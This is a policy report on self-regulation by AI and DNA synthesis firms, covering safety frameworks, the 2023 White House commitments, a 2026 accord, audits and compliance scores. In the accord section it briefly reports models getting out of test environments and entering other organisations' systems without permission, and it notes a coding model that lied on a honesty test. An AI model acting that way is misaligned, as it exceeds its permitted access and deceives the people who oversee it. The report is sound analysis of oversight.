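# Self-regulation by AI and biotech firms: disclosure, audits and liability

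## What is self-regulation, and why do AI and biotech firms practise it?

Self-regulation means that the firms in an industry write and apply the rules for their own conduct. Stockbrokers, drug makers and supermarkets have all practised it in some form, usually alongside some law. Two newer industries, AI and DNA synthesis, now rely on it to manage larger dangers. AI developers largely decide for themselves which hazards to test for and how to respond to the results, and companies that make DNA to order largely decide which orders to refuse. Critics doubt that firms will keep to such rules once doing so becomes expensive. Most proposals for making the rules reliable rest on disclosure, industry standards, outside audits, legal liability or some combination of these.

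### Four arrangements

The term covers arrangements of very different strength. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own promise | The firm | The firm | Nobody, apart from customers and the press |
| An industry code | Several firms together | The firms or their association | At most the association |
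| A code checked by outsiders | Several firms, often with government | Officials, customers or hired auditors | Depends on the scheme |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each firm, subject to official approval | The firm's own inspectors, whom officials audit | The state |

A firm can quickly change a promise it made alone, but a shared code, such as the one the leading DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders, is a little harder to abandon because the other firms notice.

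Self-regulation has more effect when outsiders check it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes one version, co-regulation, in which an industry association writes the rules and government oversees or ratifies them. One example is a code for computerised supermarket checkouts in Australia, which retailers negotiated with a government commission and consumer groups. Shoppers got a product free if the till charged the wrong price for it, which gave every customer a reason to check. The book also reports that the American stockbrokers' own association, working under a federal statute, inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, while the government regulator inspected only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association the following year. The association's coverage was much greater, but the figures don't show how tough the inspections were.

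Under enforced self-regulation, the law requires firms to write their own rules and punishes them for breaking those rules. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, set out how it would work. Each company drafts rules to fit its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company then sets up its own inspection group, and government inspectors check that this group is independent and strict. If management overrules the group, the group's director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

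Ayres and Braithwaite's ranking differs slightly from the table. They put co-regulation and enforced self-regulation on the same level, above plain self-regulation and below direct government command.

### Two industries and one external cost

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* listed the main worries about such models: they could make it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help people find and exploit flaws in software, or make copies of themselves. DNA synthesis companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send as computer files, then post it to them. Ordinary research depends on this service, but it could also supply parts of a dangerous virus to someone with no other way of getting them. The companies' main safeguard is DNA synthesis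 screening, which means checking orders and customers for danger before filling the orders. This report covers the two industries together partly because a model could help an attacker work out what to order, and a DNA company could then deliver it. The industries also share an economic problem, in that most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who neither made nor bought the product.

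Economists call this an external cost. Suppose that releasing a product earns a firm 10, in any unit of money, but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost 20,000. The expected harm is 20. The firm would bear only 1 of that, through lost customers and repairs, and strangers would bear the other 19. The firm therefore expects to gain 9 and releases the product, even though the expected net loss to everyone combined, including the firm, is 10.

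A safeguard that costs 3 and removes nine-tenths of the risk would cut expected harm from 20 to 2, a saving of 18. But the firm's own share of that harm would fall only from 1 to 0.1. The firm would be spending 3 to save 0.9, so it could refuse the safeguard without being malicious or ignorant.

The example leaves out the benefits to users, which may be large and would count in favour of release, and nobody can measure the probability of such a disaster precisely. Still, the gap between the 1 and the 20 does not depend on the exact figures. The example also fits Braithwaite's conclusion that voluntary compliance programmes stop violations that cost the company money, those that cost it nothing, and some that are profitable in the short term but damage staff discipline. Beyond these, Braithwaite wrote, companies commonly ignore what their compliance staff recommend. In the example, the firm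 will install any safeguard that costs less than 0.9, but not the one that costs 3.

### Why firms write rules anyway

Firms do adopt rules that cost them something, and some of their reasons are good for the public too.

The first reason is that companies know more about their own operations than government inspectors do. Braithwaite drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, many of them drug makers. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, without warning, for more than a week at a time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. A quality manager at another plant slipped understrength samples into the test run to see whether the laboratory would report them, which government inspectors had no legal power to do. President Trump made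 a cruder version of the point about AI in September 2026, when he told reporters that outsiders would struggle to get into such complex models. The drug companies, though, already answered to regulators who could keep a product off the market. Their example is good evidence that companies can police themselves, but much weaker evidence that they would do so without that pressure. Braithwaite likewise argued that companies may be more capable than government of regulating their business, but are not necessarily more willing.

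Law is also slow. Congress last tried to set out principles for AI in a House task force report, but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Speaker Mike Johnson now regards them as "rendered obsolete" by the technology. Premature rules can also do damage. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford points to America's environmental review law, under which full reviews sometimes take four or five years and have stalled the clean energy projects that environmentalists want. A voluntary trial lets legislators see whether a practice works before they write it into law, and Wildeford notes that aviation safety law grew out of the airlines' own standards in this way.

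But Wildeford also argues that aviation had decades to make that transition, and AI probably does not. A society can also learn by trial and error only from disasters it survives. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people there in 1911.

Reputation gives firms another motive, since a company that breaks a public promise risks trouble with customers, staff and the press. Some evidence suggests that public shaming works. Scott's *The regulatory state and beyond* describes British watchdogs, including the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office, that had no formal power to penalise the public bodies they oversaw. They advised, then warned, then named the offender in the media, and the prospect of bad publicity deterred some of those bodies. This evidence applies only partly to companies, because prisons and ministries have no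 shareholders or rivals. The threat of bad publicity also depends on somebody finding out about the breach.

Finally, firms adopt rules to avoid government regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite build much of their theory on this motive. They argue that an industry regulates itself better when it believes the state will step in if it fails, and that trade associations will then discipline members who free ride on other members' reputations. Their evidence is suggestive at best. A survey of 96 Australian agencies had found a group with enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or shutting down a broadcaster, that hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show how well those agencies met their goals.

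If the theory is right, though, a government that rules out legislation weakens the voluntary rules it praises. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, for example, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump promised the government would not support calls for "guardrails" on AI, then commended the companies a few hours later for "tremendous self-policing".

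### Three weaknesses and the remedies for them

Voluntary rules have three standard weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check whether a firm follows them, nobody punishes a firm that breaks them, and rivals need not adopt them.

Disclosure and audits are meant to let outsiders check on a firm. Under disclosure, a firm publishes its rules, its accidents and the results of its evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. But some results are too dangerous or too commercially valuable to publish, and a firm may describe itself too favourably. These limits are the case for a third-party audit, in which an outside body uses non-public information to check a firm's safety claims and practices. An auditor needs something to measure the firm against, such as a technical standard, which is an agreed written specification of how to test, build or manage something. BBB National Programs'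 *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review from accountability. A company that lets officials look at a model before release has submitted to review, but accountability usually also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for American industries, so it has an interest in the question, but the distinction is sound.

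Wildeford observes that companies can currently withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like and face few immediate consequences. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but formally dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Liability addresses this lack of punishment, because a court order to pay damages is harder to escape than a voluntary commitment.

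Such an order can rest on either of two rules. Negligence is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not the firm took reasonable care. In the example above, a firm under strict liability would bear the whole expected harm of 20, or 2 if it installed the safeguard, so it would save money by spending 3 on the safeguard. Under negligence, the firm would bear the 20 only if a court judged that skipping the safeguard was careless. Both results assume that victims can prove their case and that the firm can pay.

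Courts often decide what counts as reasonable care by looking at what comparable companies do. As Wildeford explains, a safety practice that began as a voluntary promise can therefore become the standard for judging a company in a lawsuit.

Rivals are the hardest of the three to deal with by voluntary means. A developer that spends time and money on safety may lose the race to market to one that does not, so each firm has a reason to neglect safety even if all would prefer that nobody did. Disclosure and audits do little to change this while firms can decline them. Liability and legally required standards apply to every company within a court's jurisdiction, whether or not it has signed a voluntary commitment.

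### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

The White House commitments of July 2023 were the first set of safety promises that the leading American AI companies made jointly to their government, and they show how the weaknesses look on paper. The companies made eight promises:

1. to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models in search of dangerous abilities and faults, a practice called red-teaming;
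2. to share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. to guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, against thieves and disloyal staff;
4. to reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
7. to prioritise research on bias, privacy and other social risks;
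8. to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than OpenAI's GPT-4 and any others on the market at the time. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House presented them as only a first step towards binding obligations.

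In the terms of the table, this was an industry code with a government as host. Nobody had the job of checking it, and it contained no penalty. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed a more basic gap, which is that the companies never said how the results of red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find that its model helped with weapons, report the finding and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any of the eight promises, although the preamble does include a general duty to make products safe first. Ee and O'Brien also left open whether the commitments would turn out to be a building block for regulation or a blocker to it. The main events since then have mostly added further promises:

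- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. The other three signatories were not among its founders.
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
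- February 2025: Around a further summit in Paris, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 issued frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its own.
- June 2026: By the middle of the month a new executive order had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the US government brief access to a model before release, so that officials can test it for threats to national security.
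- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, were not among the six. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported. In December the six agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

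## What do AI firms' safety frameworks commit them to?

The White House commitments of 2023 did not specify what a company should do when its tests show that a model is dangerous. Developers use safety frameworks to try to settle this in advance. The company names a harm it fears and sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it will require stronger safeguards or a halt. It then evaluates each new model to see whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must have the matching safeguards ready before someone with the authority decides whether to release the model.

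### One decision from start to finish

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". That version was in force in May 2025, when the company released its model Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than it had used before, because of the risk of biological weapons.

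Anthropic feared that someone without specialist training would use a model to build a weapon of mass destruction. It set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. To test how close Claude Opus 4 came to this threshold, Anthropic asked people in a trial to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

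The result did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, since writing a good plan is much easier than building a working weapon. But according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had required itself since October 2024 to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. It could no longer make that case with confidence for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

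Anthropic calls these safeguards ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). One set makes the model harder to misuse. In plans first published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described four layers: vetting customers who need looser limits, running programs called classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers in real time, checking conversations again more slowly afterwards, and quickly patching new "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting round the limits. The other set protects the model's weights from theft. The plans for this included requiring several people to approve any access to the weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

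Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. Regulators and outside auditors had no vote. The two decision-makers had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors.

The process led Anthropic to accept real burdens before it had proof of danger, but the company also controlled what the safeguards had to achieve. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the security half of ASL-3. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic was excused from stopping were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new text excused it from stopping any sophisticated insider. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen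 through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This reasoning is plausible, but the requirement did not bind Anthropic tightly if the company could relax it a week before having to meet it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the same sequence as Anthropic's policy but uses different labels. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026.

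| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with inventing new ones; AI systems with the access and skill to commit serious sabotage; automated research | Two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI |
| Conditions for halting | A promise to delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
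| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case rests largely on risks that rivals already pose | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Outside review | Compulsory if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks | Outside testing when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers exist |
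| Changing the text | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, the board approves after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes a list of changes | The Safety Advisory Group advises and the company's leadership decides |

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate threshold for cyberattacks, which it had to use in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. Failure to rule out the danger had also been the trigger with Claude Opus 4.

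Even a numerical threshold leaves a great deal to judgement. Anthropic will treat its automated research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress runs, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double its normal speed, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Double speed means two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, so progress at double speed would mean a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year. Applying this test requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly.

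Observers can therefore disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined non-public data on Anthropic's models as of mid-July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had now met its threshold for the doubling of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model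 and the other the direction of the company's research.

Under Anthropic's current policy, such an announcement does not automatically stop anything, because the company's promises to delay now depend on what its rivals do.

### How a company can loosen its promises

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. A news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), linked the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

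There is some logic to this, because if a terrorist can already get full instructions from one company's model, a second company's refusal prevents little. But if every developer adopts the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. If that company then lowered its safeguards further, all the others could follow. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

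Critics of the 2025 revision also doubted that the ordinary requirements were firm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what counts as having "sufficiently" minimised a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, welcomed its clearer structure and its attention to AI systems that misbehave inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. This is a good objection, because a promise to make a risk small enough restricts a company only if somebody else can tell when the company has failed.

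A company can also loosen a framework by dropping a danger from it. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The first version had a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs. The blogger thezvi rejected OpenAI's argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. thezvi accepted that society as a whole has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still watch for the danger.

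Anthropic made the larger change, rewriting its whole policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The commitment was not quite absolute in later versions. A footnote in the 2025 text allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the American government to act.

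Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy in response to more than two years of experience with its benefits and shortcomings. Its main argument in the current text is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore divided its policy into a list of safeguards that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone, and a shorter list of its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do.

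Anthropic retained two commitments to delay. The first applies if it is about to build a model that crosses the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument. It will then hold back until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

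But neither promise applies if Anthropic and a rival are both about to build such a model and the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic is then not clearly ahead, and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. A race is most dangerous in this situation. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It does undertake to "strongly consider" pausing even when neither promise applies, but this leaves the decision with the company.

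There is a fair case for the rewrite. A promise that a company is sure to break under pressure gives the public false comfort, and the new policy adds duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge in it when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it proceeds mainly because others are already creating the danger, both the board and the Trust must approve. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted report, so the company would find it hard to hide that a public version was misleading.

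However, the dilemma that Anthropic gave as its reason had not yet arisen. The company acknowledges this in the policy but calls the dilemma likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its commitment to pause when rivals had not yet forced the choice, and so lost whatever pressure the commitment put on them to match it. In place of the commitment, it mostly promises to explain itself. Those promises are worth having, and METR's review shows that they can produce real scrutiny, but a candid risk report does not prevent the company from releasing the model.

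A company can weaken its written promises and still act cautiously. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and on 30 November it did so. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, presented the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards rules he wants Congress to pass. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that developers need to slow down. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans a new policy framework on the pace of AI development, because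 it thinks policies against deploying dangerous models may need to address pace as well. These steps go further than the framework in force requires, and Anthropic could reverse them without breaching it.

Legislators have turned parts of the frameworks into law. GovAI says the frameworks provided a foundation for statutes in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. Both companies now separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. It noted that some of its internal practices go beyond those requirements, and it remains free to rewrite those additional practices.

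### Promises made together: Seoul and the 2026 accord

Industry-wide pledges could in principle solve the problem Anthropic describes, since no company would have to hold back alone. On paper, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closest to this. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks and define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body was responsible for approving them. Anthropic later refused to commit to the industry-wide safeguards unless others do the same, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that pledge.

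The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is shorter and asks for different things. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it that same day.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists those who signed for the companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The text takes up one page and the signatures another. It sets out four layers of control:

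1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
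4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the operating teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the concern with break-ins. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, and that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission.

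The accord's wording is advisory. In Mascellino's account, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish the four layers, and The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes what the accord "asked" of companies. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Trump did name the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, but catching criminals who misuse a model is different from penalising a developer that skips an audit. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to following them whether or not that happens.

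Supporters disagree about how much the accord achieves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict. Zuckerberg and Amodei more modestly called the accord a start. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, judged it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The best argument on this side is that the accord adds a regular outside check and a board committee to receive the results, which the 2023 commitments lacked. Amodei also sees steps in it similar to his own proposal for evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

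Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, rejected the whole approach. Duball quotes him arguing that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the harm, because the public bears the costs of the developers' decisions. An accord without penalties does not shift these external costs back to the companies.

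The four layers also include no capability threshold and no condition under which a company must withhold a model, and better enforcement would not fill that gap. Auditors check whether a company's controls are operating as intended, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer that had promised very little could therefore pass such an audit while one with a demanding framework failed. The value of the audits depends on the frameworks behind them, which the companies can still rewrite, and to some extent on the auditors, whom the companies hire themselves.

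## Have AI firms kept their voluntary promises?

Critics who accuse AI companies of going back on their word may mean any of three things. A company breaks a promise when it does something it promised not to do or misses a deadline it had accepted. A promise is weak if it is worded so loosely that almost any conduct would satisfy it. A company rewrites a promise when it replaces it with a less demanding one, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. The public may be equally exposed in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A fine can deter a company from breaking a promise, but it doesn't make a weak promise stricter, and a company can avoid the fine by rewriting the promise first.

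A company can also defend rewriting a promise on grounds that would not excuse breaking one. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to a dangerous ability could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. Gallagher reports this account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under the pressure. But a company in that position could keep a strict promise on paper by testing leniently, and outsiders would see no breach.

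### The White House commitments, scored

The most detailed check on any set of promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to guard model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point only if material it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of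 company and question, and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

| Company | Share of the 30 points, rounded |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
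| Apple | 13% |

Scores ranged from 83.3 per cent for OpenAI to 13.3 per cent for Apple, with an average of 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none got full marks. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where they averaged 34.4 per cent and eight scored zero.

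A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish what they did. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security, and it may have good reason to say nothing, because a detailed description of its security would help a thief. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Still, each of the three points on weights went to at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed something without much danger.

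The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many earned those points automatically because they make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment only asked companies to commit "generally" to such things, and there was no agreed level of effort that would count as failure.

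The 53 per cent is therefore roughly the share of promises that an outsider could confirm from the companies' own publications about seventeen months after the first seven signed, not the share that companies kept. The study also cannot show how much of this conduct the commitments caused. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every kind of danger that the commitments listed. The pattern fits the economics of external costs, in which firms readily adopt safeguards that pay for themselves, although OpenAI and Anthropic went further.

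### Newer grades

The study's evidence stops at the end of 2024. The most recent broad assessment is the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered public documents, sent the companies a survey, and passed the results to seven outside experts, who gave letter grades in six areas covering 37 indicators. The overall score is an average on the US grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

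| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
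| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Unlike the White House study, these grades measure each company against an absolute standard of good practice. An F for Mistral, the leading European developer, therefore does not mean that it broke its promises, because it may have promised very little. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed.

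eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores also do not certify how safely any particular model performs. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and use of outside testers. Within weeks, one of its evaluations had led to a break-in at another company. The Future of Life Institute gave a more useful warning in the index when it recommended that OpenAI assess the dangers of using a model internally before staff use it widely.

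The reviewers' harshest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) called this a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim is stronger than the companies' policies support, at least for OpenAI, whose framework still forbids releasing a High-capability model without sufficient safeguards. But the clause about less careful rivals allows OpenAI to change which safeguards count as sufficient.

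### From missing documents to disputed ones

In 2024 and 2025 the usual complaint was that companies had published their safety frameworks late or not at all. xAI issued a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments.

Most of the leading developers have since caught up. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. In mid-2026, however, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, so it broke its promise.

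The debate has now moved to whether companies follow the frameworks they have. xAI is the clearest case. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models act on their own, which arguably increases the risk that they escape human control. If the framework contained no exception for coding models, xAI broke it, and a limit does not really constrain a company that can add exceptions after seeing the score. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just within the limit.

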